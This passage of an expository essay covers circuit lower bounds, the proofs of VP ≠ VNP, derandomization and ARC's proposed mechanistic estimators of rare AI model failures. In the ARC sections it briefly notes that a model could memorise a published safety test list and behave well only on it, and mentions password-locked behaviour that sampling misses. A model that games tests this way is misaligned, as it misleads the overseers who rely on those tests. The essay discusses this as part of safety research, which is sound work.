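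A guarantee that even networks of 2^(n^ε) gates, for some ε > 0, can't forge signatures also has no natural proof. If the guarantee is false, it has no proof at all. If it is true, then strong pseudorandom functions exist, because they can be built from any secure signature scheme, and they rule out a natural proof. This argument needs no unproved assumption, but it doesn't quite carry over to a guarantee about networks of polynomial size alone, since the pseudorandom functions might then be too weak to fool an attacker who has the whole truth table.

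### The assumption behind the barrier

For P ≠ NP itself, the natural proofs barrier depends on the existence of pseudorandom functions, which nobody has proved. Baker, Gill and Solovay, by contrast, proved that their oracles exist. If P = NP, pseudorandom functions don't exist. They might not exist even if P ≠ NP, because distinguishing them from random functions may be easier than solving NP-complete problems. Natural proofs would then remain a possible route to P ≠ NP.

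The evidence for the assumption is good, though. Naor and Reingold built pseudorandom functions that are secure unless factoring and a related problem, the discrete logarithm, have algorithms that run in time 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0. The best algorithms known at the time of Aaronson's 2017 survey took about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps. The attacker has more time than that, 2^O(n), but with keys of n⁴ bits, breaking the function would take about 2^(n^(4/3)) steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of 2^n. Banerjee and colleagues based another construction on the difficulty of solving linear equations that contain random errors.

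Both constructions need only a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds some value. Aaronson notes that neural networks use gates like these. So if either assumption holds, natural proofs can't establish strong limits even on networks with a fixed number of layers. The table shows how closely the barrier matched the progress of circuit lower bounds up to 2017.

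| Polynomial-size circuits | Pseudorandom functions? | Strong lower bounds in 2017? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates | None | Yes, for parity |
| The same, plus gates that test whether the number of 1s is divisible by a fixed prime | None | Yes, for majority |
| The same, but testing divisibility by 6 | No known candidates | No |
| Fixed depth, with threshold gates | Yes, if factoring is hard enough | No |
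| Any depth | Yes, if factoring is hard enough | No |

In November 2026 Aaronson predicted that AI systems will discover algorithms that break cryptosystems now in use. Breaking one of them wouldn't remove the natural proofs barrier, which holds as long as at least one family of pseudorandom functions remains secure.

Some proofs avoid the barrier. Diagonalization can show that a function is hard by using the function's ability to simulate every fast program. Random functions lack this ability, so the argument doesn't meet the largeness condition. Proofs that rely on symmetry can also avoid the barrier, because symmetry is rare too. A random graph is almost certainly an expander, meaning that a random walk on it quickly becomes thoroughly mixed. Deciding whether an arbitrary graph is an expander is NP-hard, but mathematicians can prove it for specific graphs that they build to be highly symmetric,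 since a proof can be much easier when it has to cover only one object.

### Natural proofs for arithmetic circuits

Arithmetic circuits compute polynomials by adding and multiplying numbers, so a natural proof about them uses a property of polynomials. The program that checks for this property reads a table of the polynomial's values over a finite field, and the property has to be common among polynomials of the given degree.

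Lower bounds for arithmetic circuits have usually relied on a measure of progress, often the rank of a matrix. We can split a polynomial's variables into two groups, X and Y, and write its values in a matrix with a row for each 0–1 setting of X and a column for each 0–1 setting of Y. A product g(X)·h(Y) gives a matrix of rank at most 1, so a sum of r such products gives rank at most r. If each group has ten variables and the matrix has full rank, any such sum for the polynomial therefore needs at least 1,024 products. Ran Raz used a subtler version of this argument in 2004 to prove that the size of certain formulas for the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial. Arguments like this are natural because rank is easy to compute and a random matrix over a large field almost always has full rank. According to Aaronson, all the arithmetic circuit lower bounds he surveyed in 2017 were natural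 too.

Whether that matters depends on whether small arithmetic circuits can compute pseudorandom polynomials, which theorists disagreed about. The standard pseudorandom functions treat their input as a string of bits. If we replace their gates with additions and multiplications, the resulting polynomial has exponentially large degree, whereas VP allows only polynomial degree.

In 2008 Aaronson proposed the determinant of a d × d matrix, with random linear functions of the variables as its entries, as a candidate pseudorandom polynomial. When d = 2, it is easy to tell from a random polynomial. It is a sum of two products of linear functions, so as a quadratic form it has rank at most 4, while a random quadratic form in 100 variables has rank close to 100. Aaronson conjectured that for large d, telling these determinants from random polynomials takes time exponential in some power of d. He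 thought the gap in the evidence was partly social, because cryptographers work with bits and had little reason to look for pseudorandom polynomials or to test proposals like this one.

### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP within about four hours of each other. Anthropic proved that arithmetic circuits for the permanent of an n × n matrix need at least

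exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

gates, and OpenAI proved a bound of exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))). Here Ω stands for "at least some positive constant times". Both bounds eventually outgrow every polynomial, since n^k is exp(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for any fixed k.

Both bounds overtake polynomials very slowly. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm natural, Anthropic's bound would overtake n^10 at about n = 10^434, and OpenAI's at about n = 10^4343. At n = 1,000, Anthropic's formula would give about 500,000 gates, fewer than the million matrix entries that a circuit must take as input. The best known circuits for the permanent have about 2^n gates, so the number of gates needed could be far higher than either bound.

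Over a field where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. Separating VP from VNP there requires a different polynomial. Anthropic's paper *VP ≠ VNP over every field* covers this case too.

Aaronson says the two proofs look similar, and describes a "highly nontrivial" step that compresses or shortens something, followed by a diagonalization. Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, a tool Volker Strassen developed to study matrix multiplication, to split the problem into two cases. A rank argument handles one case and a diagonalization handles the other.

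According to Aaronson, the diagonalization should take the proofs past the natural proofs barrier. Rank arguments are usually natural, so the rank case alone would probably not have been enough if pseudorandom polynomials exist. The proofs don't settle whether such polynomials exist. Aaronson's random determinants may still be pseudorandom polynomials, since a proof that isn't natural provides no test for recognising them.

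Both releases include a version for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes Anthropic's version as 324 files with about 73,000 lines, alongside a 70-page paper. An internal research model of Claude found the result and wrote both the paper and the Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) explains that readers need to run some tests before relying on Lean code written by AI systems. Lean can't check whether the formal theorem means what its title says, but readers can check this by reading the definitions and the final statement rather than all 73,000 lines. Aaronson considers the level of certainty well beyond what journals normally demand.

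### How long a barrier lasts

Leslie Valiant posed VP versus VNP in 1979, and the problem remained open for 47 years. Diagonalization was available the whole time, and theorists had known since the 1990s that it avoids the natural proofs barrier, but nobody knew how to make it work for arithmetic circuits. A barrier theorem holds as long as its assumptions do, but it can't be used to estimate when someone will find a different type of proof.

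It also doesn't show where that proof will come from. Many theorists had put their hopes in Geometric Complexity Theory, a programme by Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni that aims to use algebraic geometry to exploit the symmetries of the permanent and determinant. Its first target was to show that the permanent of an n × n matrix can't be written as the determinant of a matrix of polynomial size. For n = 2, flipping one sign is enough to write the permanent as a determinant, because the permanent of the matrix with rows a, b and c, d is ad + bc, which is the determinant of the matrix with rows a, −b and c, d. The new bounds imply that the size of the determinant's matrix must grow faster than any polynomial in n. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge said the proofs go far beyond the techniques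 mathematicians previously had.

### Why P ≠ NP does not follow

An arithmetic circuit for the permanent can only add and multiply, and its output must be correct as a polynomial, for every numerical input. A Boolean circuit can apply any logical operation to the bits of its input. It can compare two 16-bit numbers with at most a few hundred gates, whereas no arithmetic circuit computes max(a, b) for all real numbers, because max(a, b) isn't a polynomial. The usual artificial neuron, max(0, z), isn't a polynomial either. VP ≠ VNP therefore doesn't limit what ordinary neural networks can compute, and it doesn't directly help a developer who wants to stop an agent from forging signatures.

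Boolean and arithmetic circuits also differ in how hard they are to analyse. Deciding whether a Boolean AND of ORs ever outputs 1 is NP-complete, but the randomized test for polynomial identities quickly decides whether an arithmetic circuit in VP computes a nonzero polynomial. Computational Complexity uses this example to show that arithmetic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones.

A direct Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP would concern #P, the class of functions that count the certificates of an NP problem. The permanent is complete for this class even when every matrix entry is 0 or 1. The counterpart would state that polynomial-size Boolean circuits with about (log n)² layers can't compute all #P functions. It limits the layers because every circuit in VP has an equivalent one that is this shallow. Fortnow notes that this statement is weaker than NP ⊄ P/poly, and VP ≠ VNP doesn't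 imply even this weaker statement. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) adds that the only known implication between the two problems is that a stronger form of P ≠ NP implies VP ≠ VNP.

A fast method for computing permanents of 0–1 matrices would prove P = NP, because counting an NP problem's certificates reveals whether any exist. The new theorem, VP ≠ VNP, rules out the most direct method, a small arithmetic circuit for the permanent, so a fast method would have to use the fact that the entries are bits. Gil observes that many problems do become easier with access to bits, but that it isn't clear how this would help with the permanent. The theorem is weak evidence for P ≠ NP, since as far as anyone knows P = NP could hold even if permanents are hard to compute. It raised Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP by one percentage point.

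OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication has the same limitation. It covers only circuits that add, subtract, multiply and divide, and shows that they need at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Gasarch writes on the Computational Complexity blog that there is no such proof for Boolean circuits, though he thinks the bound probably holds there too.

Experts disagree about how close P versus NP is to being resolved. 张 reports that Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford thinks the problem still needs new mathematical methods. Fortnow likens using language models on it to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. But after the matrix multiplication result, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

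## Derandomization and estimating failure without sampling

A developer who can't prove that a model never fails could try to measure how often it does. The usual way is to run the model on random prompts and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p and m independent prompts give an observed rate of q, then by Hoeffding's bound

Pr[|q − p| ≥ ε] ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

About 72,500 prompts are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 0.01 with a one-in-a-million risk of a larger error, since ln(2,000,000)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 72,500. The number of prompts needed doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of possible prompts.

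This works well for a model that fails on 3% of prompts, but it's useless for one that fails on one in a billion, which would still be about one failure a day for a service that handles a billion prompts a day. The chance that 72,500 prompts include even one such failure is about 1 in 14,000, so the developer will almost certainly see the same result as for a perfectly safe model. The developer would need to test about three billion prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If the failure depends on a 128-bit password, no feasible sample will contain the password.

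The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains in *Competing with sampling* (2025) how an estimate based on a model's internal structure could do better than sampling. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each holds on one prompt in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The catastrophe rate is then about 10^(−18). Estimating the three rates takes about three million samples, whereas seeing a catastrophe would take about 10^18.

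A modest first target for such methods is to match sampling without randomness. Complexity theorists call this problem derandomization and have studied it for decades. It is closely tied to circuit lower bounds.

### Turning hard functions into random-looking bits

Suppose the developer asks for a deterministic program that estimates every circuit's share of bad inputs to within 0.01, in time polynomial in the circuit's size. If such a program exists, then P = BPP. Any BPP algorithm, with its input fixed, can be written as a circuit that takes the algorithm's random bits as inputs. The circuit outputs 1 on at least 2/3 of those inputs if the correct answer is yes, and on at most 1/3 if it is no. If we count the inputs that produce a 1 as bad, the program's estimate is accurate enough to distinguish the two cases.

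Most theorists expect P = BPP, largely because of a method that converts hard functions into pseudorandom bits. A pseudorandom generator G stretches a seed of k bits into m bits. It fools circuits of size m if every such circuit C satisfies

|Pr[C(x) = 1] − Pr[C(G(y)) = 1]| < 1/m,

where x is a random string of m bits and y is a random seed. A deterministic program can then estimate C's share of bad inputs by running C on G(y) for all 2^k seeds. If k = 3·log₂ m, that is m³ runs.

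The pseudorandom functions behind the natural proofs barrier have to be fast to compute, even though they fool attackers with much more time. Nisan and Wigderson noticed that an estimator doesn't need a fast generator. The estimator goes through all 2^k seeds anyway, so the generator can also take time exponential in k, and can be slower than the circuits it fools.

1. Choose a function f of n bits that a program can compute in time 2^O(n) but that small circuits can't predict, meaning that none of them agrees with f on noticeably more than half of all inputs.
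2. Choose m sets of n positions in the seed, such that any two sets share only a few positions.
3. To get the i-th output bit, apply f to the seed bits in the i-th set.

For instance, nine seed bits can fill a 3 × 3 grid. The rows, columns and diagonals, including diagonals that wrap round the edges, make 12 lines of three positions, and no two lines share more than one position. Applying f to the three bits on each line turns the nine bits into 12. Larger designs can turn a seed of O(log m) bits into m bits.

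Suppose some circuit C of size m could distinguish the generator's output from random bits. If we replace the output bits with truly random ones, one at a time, C's acceptance rate changes by at least 1/m in total, so one of the m replacements, say the i-th, must change it by at least 1/m². C can therefore help predict the i-th bit from the bits before it. We then fix the seed bits outside the i-th set at the values that make the prediction best. Each earlier bit now depends only on the few positions that its set shares with the i-th, so a small lookup table can supply it. Together, C and the tables form a small circuit that predicts f better than chance, which contradicts the assumption that no such circuit exists.

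But f has to be hard to predict on random inputs, whereas a circuit lower bound implies only that every small circuit fails on at least one input. Impagliazzo and Wigderson closed this gap in 1997. Kabanets (2003), in *Derandomization*, explains a later version of the argument that uses error-correcting codes. It encodes the truth table of a function that is hard in the worst case, which produces the longer truth table of a new function g. A circuit that agrees with g on slightly more than half of all inputs gives a badly corrupted copy of g's truth table. The decoder turns that copy into a short list of candidates, one of which is the original function. So a small circuit that predicts g would yield a small circuit that computes the original function on every input.

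Impagliazzo and Wigderson concluded that P = BPP if some problem solvable in time 2^O(n) needs circuits of size at least 2^(δn), for some δ > 0 and all large n. Under the weaker assumption that some problem in EXP lacks polynomial-size circuits, deterministic programs can solve every BPP problem in subexponential time, though only at infinitely many input lengths.

### What a deterministic estimator would prove

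A pseudorandom generator also gives a hard function. Given a generator G, let f(x) = 0 if x is the first k + 1 bits of some output of G, and let f(x) = 1 for every other string x of k + 1 bits. G has at most 2^k outputs, so f is 1 on at least half of all such strings but never on the first k + 1 bits of an output of G. A circuit of size m that computed f could therefore distinguish G's outputs from random bits, so no such circuit exists.

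An estimator might not use a generator, though. Goldreich proved in *In a World of P=BPP* that generators sufficient for derandomization exist if P = BPP holds even for problems where the program has to be right only on certain inputs. But such a generator may be tailored to a given string, such as the description of the circuit under test, so its existence doesn't directly imply a circuit lower bound.

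Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson found another route to one. They proved that a deterministic polynomial-time estimator that works for every circuit would imply NEXP ⊄ P/poly. Suppose such an estimator exists and every NEXP problem nevertheless has polynomial-size circuits. The contradiction comes in two steps:

- Small circuits for NEXP imply NEXP = MA, where MA is the version of NP with a randomized checker.
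- The estimator implies MA = NP, because a program that has the certificate can estimate the randomized checker's acceptance rate without random bits.

So NEXP = NP. This is false, because checkers with exponential time can handle more problems than checkers with polynomial time.

The first step is the hard one, and the floor-tiling problem illustrates it. If the exponentially many tiles in a plan of the floor follow a pattern, a small circuit may be able to compute the tile at any given position. Suppose every floor that has a plan has one that a small circuit can describe. A program can then try all small circuits in exponential time and needs no certificate, so NEXP = EXP, and an earlier theorem gives EXP = MA when EXP has small circuits. Now suppose instead that some floors have only plans that no small circuit describes. Anyone who guesses such a plan and checks it has the truth table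 of a hard function, which can be used in a Nisan–Wigderson generator. That would make MA so easy that, by a diagonalization, it couldn't equal EXP, which contradicts the earlier theorem if EXP has small circuits.

The theorem requires much less than a polynomial-time estimator. The estimator may take subexponential time and use a certificate, as long as it checks the certificate.

The existence of a deterministic estimator would imply that NEXP ⊄ P/poly. Most theorists expect that to be true, so the implication is no reason to doubt that such an estimator exists, but a proof that it exists couldn't algebrize.

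### Identity testing after VP ≠ VNP

Impagliazzo and Kabanets proved a similar theorem about polynomial identity testing for arithmetic circuits, a problem that has a fast randomized test. They showed that a fast deterministic test would imply at least one of two lower bounds: that NEXP ⊄ P/poly, or that the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits.

The proof relies on computing a permanent from smaller ones. For the matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, the permanent is 1 × 93 + 2 × 78 + 3 × 67 = 450, where 93, 78 and 67 are the permanents of 2 × 2 matrices. A circuit claimed to compute permanents is correct if it satisfies this rule at every size up to n, and at each size the rule is a polynomial identity. With a fast deterministic test for such identities, a small circuit for the permanent would therefore be a certificate that a fast program could check. If the permanent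 had small circuits, NP would then contain every problem that a fast program could solve with the help of permanents. If NEXP also had small Boolean circuits, it would equal MA, and a fast program with access to permanents can solve everything in MA. NEXP would then again equal NP, which is false.

Until November 2026 both lower bounds were open, so a fast deterministic identity test would have proved something new, as would a proof of P = BPP, since identity testing is in BPP. The proof of VP ≠ VNP has now established the second lower bound. The theorem's conclusion is therefore true whether or not a fast deterministic test exists, and the theorem is no longer a reason to think that finding one is hard. In 2003 Kabanets listed as open the question of whether P = BPP by itself implies any Boolean circuit lower bound for NEXP, which this theorem can't be used to answer. The result about estimators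 for Boolean circuits is unaffected, so the developer's program would still prove NEXP ⊄ P/poly.

In the other direction, VP ≠ VNP gives a new algorithm. Impagliazzo and Kabanets also proved that if the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits, then a deterministic program can test identities between arithmetic formulas in subexponential time, at infinitely many input lengths. (In a formula, unlike in a circuit, each intermediate result feeds into only one gate.) The permanent serves as the hard function in a Nisan–Wigderson generator. The assumption has now been proved, so the conclusion holds unconditionally. The restriction on input lengths can probably be removed too, because the new lower bounds hold at every large size. The algorithm doesn't help with ordinary neural networks, because their neurons don't compute polynomials.

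Derandomization also made progress elsewhere in 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes a deterministic parallel algorithm for pairing n men with n women so that the two people in each pair are willing to date each other. It takes time polynomial in log n on polynomially many processors. Algorithms this fast had been known since the 1980s, but they needed random bits. In October OpenAI proved L = RL = BPL, meaning that randomness adds no power to programs whose memory grows only like log n. Kabanets had listed this as following from an unproved lower bound. OpenAI later released a Lean proof, according to Computational Complexity. Neither result covers general circuits, where the link to NEXP applies.

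### Beating exhaustive search

Ryan Williams showed that even a slight improvement on exhaustive search would prove a lower bound. Suppose a deterministic program can decide in time 2^n/s(n) whether a circuit with n inputs ever outputs 1, where s(n) grows faster than any polynomial, and suppose it can do this for circuits of every polynomial size. Then NEXP ⊄ P/poly.

In the floor-tiling problem, suppose the floor has 2^n positions and every NEXP problem has small circuits. By the argument above, every floor with a valid plan has one that a small circuit describes. A program can guess that circuit and then build a second one, which takes a position as input and outputs 1 if the tile there clashes with a neighbour. The plan is valid exactly when the second circuit never outputs 1. This is the developer's safety question, with clashing tiles in place of forbidden outputs. Checking every position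 takes about 2^n steps, and Williams's hypothetical program needs noticeably fewer. It would therefore speed up checking for every problem whose certificates take about 2^n steps to check, which the hierarchy theorem for such checkers rules out.

An estimator with the same running time would also work. The PCP theorem lets us rewrite the plan so that any invalid plan has clashes at a large share of positions, and the estimator only has to distinguish that share from zero.

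If a circuit with n inputs has any bad input, its failure rate is at least 2^(−n), or about one in a billion when n is 30. By Williams's theorem, a deterministic estimator that could always tell a rate of 2^(−n) from zero in noticeably fewer than 2^n steps would prove NEXP ⊄ P/poly, because it would beat exhaustive search. If its running time were polynomial in n, it would prove P = NP.

Williams himself found a fast enough algorithm for fixed-depth circuits with gates that test divisibility by any fixed number, including 6. He used it to prove that some NEXP problem has no polynomial-size circuits of this type. (This is weaker than the bounds for parity and majority, which are problems in P.)

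The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't supply the algorithm that Williams's theorem needs for general circuits. Anthropic's deterministic algorithm counts the satisfying inputs of a 3-SAT formula, so it computes the failure rate exactly for circuits of that form. But translating a general circuit into 3-SAT adds a variable for every gate, so for a circuit with n inputs and n² gates the running time exceeds 2^n. Fortnow makes a similar point on the blog Computational Complexity about the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2^n steps. For a circuit with only 10n gates, the formula has about 11n variables, so the new algorithms beat exhaustive search once n is large enough. Williams's method may therefore yield results about circuits of linear size.

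### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants to estimate failure rates for adversarial training. The developer searches for a distribution D of prompts on which the model fails as often as possible, and trains the model to fail less often on D. This requires estimating the failure rate on D at every step, even when it is far too small to measure by sampling. Sometimes nobody can sample from D at all. If a model would misbehave when its prompt contained the factors of RSA-2048, ARC would like to train the model not to do so without knowing the factors.

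ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. In its average-case form, it states that for any architecture and degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on random instances of the architecture. The fuller version concerns a network M with parameters θ, which takes a context c and a random input x. For every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

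- G runs in time O(1/ε²) times the running time of M, which is about what it takes to run 1/ε² samples;
- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))], which is the expected squared error of those samples;
- G is mechanistic.

The context is included so that π can't just contain the average output. Because the contexts are random and π is too short to list the answers for all of them, it has to contain some information about how the network works.

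ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but informally, a mechanistic estimate can't rely on the assumption that uncomputed outputs resemble computed ones. Suppose a network has 2^n possible inputs and a rough structural argument suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2^n, because the structural argument still suggests an average of 0 on the other inputs. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator can't give 1 until it has that explanation.

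A mechanistic estimator may still use randomness. A later post on ARC's website, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives the example of estimating the average of λ(i) over the numbers up to 2^30, where λ(i) is either +1 or −1, depending on whether the count of i's prime factors (including repeats) is even or odd. We can pick 1,000 of these numbers at random, add up their λ values and divide by 2^30 instead of by 1,000. This assumes that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers behave as if they were independent. If so, the true average is around 2^(−15), or 0.00003, and the estimate is off by about that much, whereas an ordinary sample of 1,000 would typically be off by 0.03. If the independence assumption is wrong, the estimate could be very inaccurate, but ARC argues that a further argument would then exist to correct it, and that the estimator could take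 this argument as part of π.

The principle guarantees little about very rare failures. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in a billion, and the estimator has time for a million runs, so that ε = 0.001. The variance of the output is about 10^(−9), so the permitted error is the square root of 10^(−6) × 10^(−9), or about 3 × 10^(−8), which is 30 times the failure rate. An estimator that always returned zero would meet the condition. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will far outperform sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit, but the principle doesn't imply this.

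### Cumulant propagation and random products

ARC's most developed estimator is for the average output of multilayer perceptrons (networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next) with random weights. The inputs are independent and normally distributed.

The simplest approach is to compute each neuron's average from the averages in the previous layer, as if the neurons in that layer were independent. This can go wrong even in a tiny circuit. In (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), each bracket is 1 a quarter of the time, so multiplying gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because both brackets contain x₂. Adding the covariance of the two brackets, which is 1/16, corrects the error.

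Means and covariances are the first two orders of cumulants, which are statistics that describe how groups of variables vary together. ARC's algorithm, cumulant propagation, works in four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has variance 1, and all other cumulants are zero.
2. Replace each neuron's function, such as max(0, z), with a polynomial that approximates it well for typical values of z.
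3. Use the polynomial to estimate the cumulants of the next layer, keeping mainly those up to order d, where d is the largest whole number with n^d < 1/ε² and n is the number of neurons in a layer.
4. Repeat for each layer, and read off the mean of the output.

With 1,000 neurons per layer and time for two million runs, d is 2, so the algorithm tracks means and about half a million covariances. With time for two billion runs, it can also track third-order cumulants.

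In 2025 ARC reported that the algorithm was competitive with sampling in experiments. ARC also had a proof sketch for very wide networks of fixed depth, with 1/ε polynomial in the width. According to the later post, the algorithm reaches a given average error with less computation than sampling.

ARC has also studied quantities that are averages of products of random functions. One is the probability that a random point lies on the positive side of each of k random planes through the origin. With 30 planes in a space of many dimensions, this is roughly 2^(−30). ARC's algorithm multiplies in one plane's condition at a time, and after each step it replaces the product with the best low-degree polynomial approximation to keep the calculation from growing exponentially. Similar methods estimate the permanent of a random matrix and the number of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. They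 match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors, except on some permanents, where they are worse than sampling by more than that.

In all these problems the parameters are random, so π has nothing to explain. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where gradient descent trains only the second layer of weights. For these networks, π lists coefficients that a program could learn while monitoring the training. Recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step, are likely to be much harder because they can run any program.

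### If "mechanistic" meant "deterministic"

ARC's 2025 post offers a rule of thumb for recognising mechanistic estimators by whether they avoid random and pseudorandom sampling. The post calls the rule "not entirely correct", but a reader could easily take it for a definition. Suppose a reader did, and also required the estimator to be accurate for every context instead of on average.

Let the context c be the description of a circuit, and let M(c, x) run that circuit on x. M has no other parameters, so there is no π. An output of 0 or 1 has variance at most 1/4, so with ε = 0.02 the error is at most 0.01, and G can take as long as about 2,500 runs of the circuit. G would then be a fast, deterministic estimator for every circuit. Proving that such a G exists would prove P = BPP and NEXP ⊄ P/poly.

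ARC doesn't claim either part of this. It says in the later post that mechanistic estimators may use randomness, and in the 2025 post it calls accuracy for every context "too much to ask for".

Being deterministic isn't enough to make a program mechanistic, either. Suppose a program always tests the same 2,500 inputs. If we choose the list at random, the expected squared error, averaged over contexts, is exactly what the principle allows, so at least one fixed list does no worse. A program that uses that list is deterministic and accurate enough, but its estimate relies on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones, which ARC wants to avoid.

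### What the weaker guarantees give up

A developer can weaken the requirement on a deterministic estimator in several ways, and only some of them remove the link to open questions.

| What the deterministic estimator has to do | What its existence would imply |
|---|---|
| Be right about every circuit | P = BPP and NEXP ⊄ P/poly |
| Be right about every circuit, given a certificate that it checks | NEXP ⊄ P/poly |
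| Be wrong only about circuits that no fast program can find | EXP ≠ BPP |
| Be right about most networks from one named distribution | No known answer to an open question |
| Be right about every circuit, given an explanation that it trusts | Nothing, since the explanation can state the answer |
| Be right about every circuit of a given size, given advice | Nothing, since Adleman's argument already proves it |

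*Towards Free Lunch Derandomization from Necessary Assumptions (And OWFs)*, by Ball, Chen and Tell, shows that under various hardness assumptions, including one-way functions, programs can be derandomized with almost no slowdown if we allow errors that no fast program can find. Proving that this is possible without such assumptions would still prove EXP ≠ BPP, a long-standing conjecture. If EXP equalled BPP, the method would apply to a problem in EXP built by diagonalization to defeat every fast deterministic program, and errors on that problem are easy to find. Errors that no fast program can find could still matter in practice, because training is itself a search for networks and uses far more computing power than anyone would spend on one estimate. A guarantee about what polynomial-time programs can find may therefore have little bearing on a particular training run.

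Restricting the guarantee to a single distribution, such as networks with random weights, removes the implication but also most of the reassurance, because trained networks are nothing like random ones, and random weights would almost never produce a password-locked behaviour. ARC's later post raises a further difficulty with indistinguishability obfuscation, which most cryptographers believe is possible. As the post describes it, this is a way of rewriting programs that hides everything except their input-output behaviour from fast observers. If someone had obfuscated a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless.

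ARC proposes watching the training and recording structure as it appears. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a second program runs alongside the training and writes π, taking at most a constant factor more time than the training. If it took as long as the training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

The implication no longer holds because the estimator has to use π without checking it. ARC gives an example in which checking might be impossible. Suppose the training procedure tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The second program, which watched training, can report this but can't give a short proof of it. If π had to be checkable, ARC would let the estimator run longer by a factor equal to the number of parameters, which means a trillion times longer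 for a trillion-parameter model. ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible. It defends relying on an unchecked π by saying that the guarantee already covers the explanations the second program produces. But the guarantee is an average over the random choices made in training, so it permits an occasional run in which π is badly wrong, and the developer may have only one run. The guarantee also assumes that an adequate π exists, which rests on ARC's belief that surprising behaviour always has an explanation.

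Advice removes the implication without requiring trust in an explanation of the particular model. Adleman's proof that BPP ⊆ P/poly works for estimation too. A given architecture with a trillion 16-bit weights allows 2^(1.6 × 10^13) models. By Hoeffding's bound, the chance that a random list of prompts misestimates a given model's failure rate by 0.01 or more shrinks exponentially with the length of the list. With about 5.5 × 10^16 prompts, the chance of misjudging at least one model falls below 1. Some fixed list therefore estimates the failure rate of every such model to within 0.01, and a random list only slightly longer almost certainly does too.

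The drawback is that the list grows in proportion to the number of weights, much like the extra time that checkable explanations would need. Catching every model that fails on at least one prompt in a billion would take about 10^22 prompts. A shorter list is safe only if it stays out of the training data. If a developer published a list of 72,500 test prompts, a model with a trillion weights would have more than enough capacity to memorise them and behave well only on those.

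## The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's estimators can beat sampling on a trained network only if the network's behavior has an explanation. ARC expects such explanations to exist because of a more general belief about mathematics, which it takes from Timothy Gowers.

*What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements* (Gowers, 2023) asks how mathematicians can be confident of unproved statements. For example, they widely believe that each digit makes up 10% of the decimal expansion of π. Suppose that 11% of the first million digits were 3s. In a million random digits, that share would be 33 standard deviations above average, so mathematicians would look for a reason. Gowers's "no-miracle" principle, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, is that surprising mathematical statements are true only if there is a reason for them. Nobody has found any sign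 of a reason for some digits of π to be more common than others, so they probably aren't.

An explanation for a mathematical pattern can fall short of a proof. For example, 13 of the primes below 100 leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 and only 11 leave remainder 1, and in a certain sense this lead persists among larger primes. ARC points out that mathematicians understand roughly why, but when it wrote in 2025, the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

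Gowers applies the principle only to sufficiently natural statements, but *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) argues that his account of how mathematicians work is still in tension with results from theoretical computer science. For instance, if NP ≠ coNP, some safe circuits have no short certificate of safety, so any reason for their safety must be long or weaker than a proof.

### A conjecture about reversible circuits

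In February 2025, Eric Neyman of ARC proposed a precise version of the no-coincidence principle for circuits. Circuits are simple, but they can express a lot of mathematics. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is equivalent to a statement about a family of circuits.

Neyman's conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate's outputs determine its inputs. Such a circuit C has as many output bits as input bits, here 3n, and maps different inputs to different outputs. An input is a hit if both it and C's output on it end in n zeros. The coincidence, written P(C), is that C has no hits.

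To see how unlikely this is, take n = 10. There are 2^20 inputs that end in ten zeros, or about a million. If C behaved like a random permutation, each of them would be a hit with probability about 1/1,024, so we would expect about 1,024 hits. The chance of none is

(1 − 2^(−10))^(2^20) ≈ e^(−1024) ≈ 10^(−445).

For general n it is about e^(−2^n).

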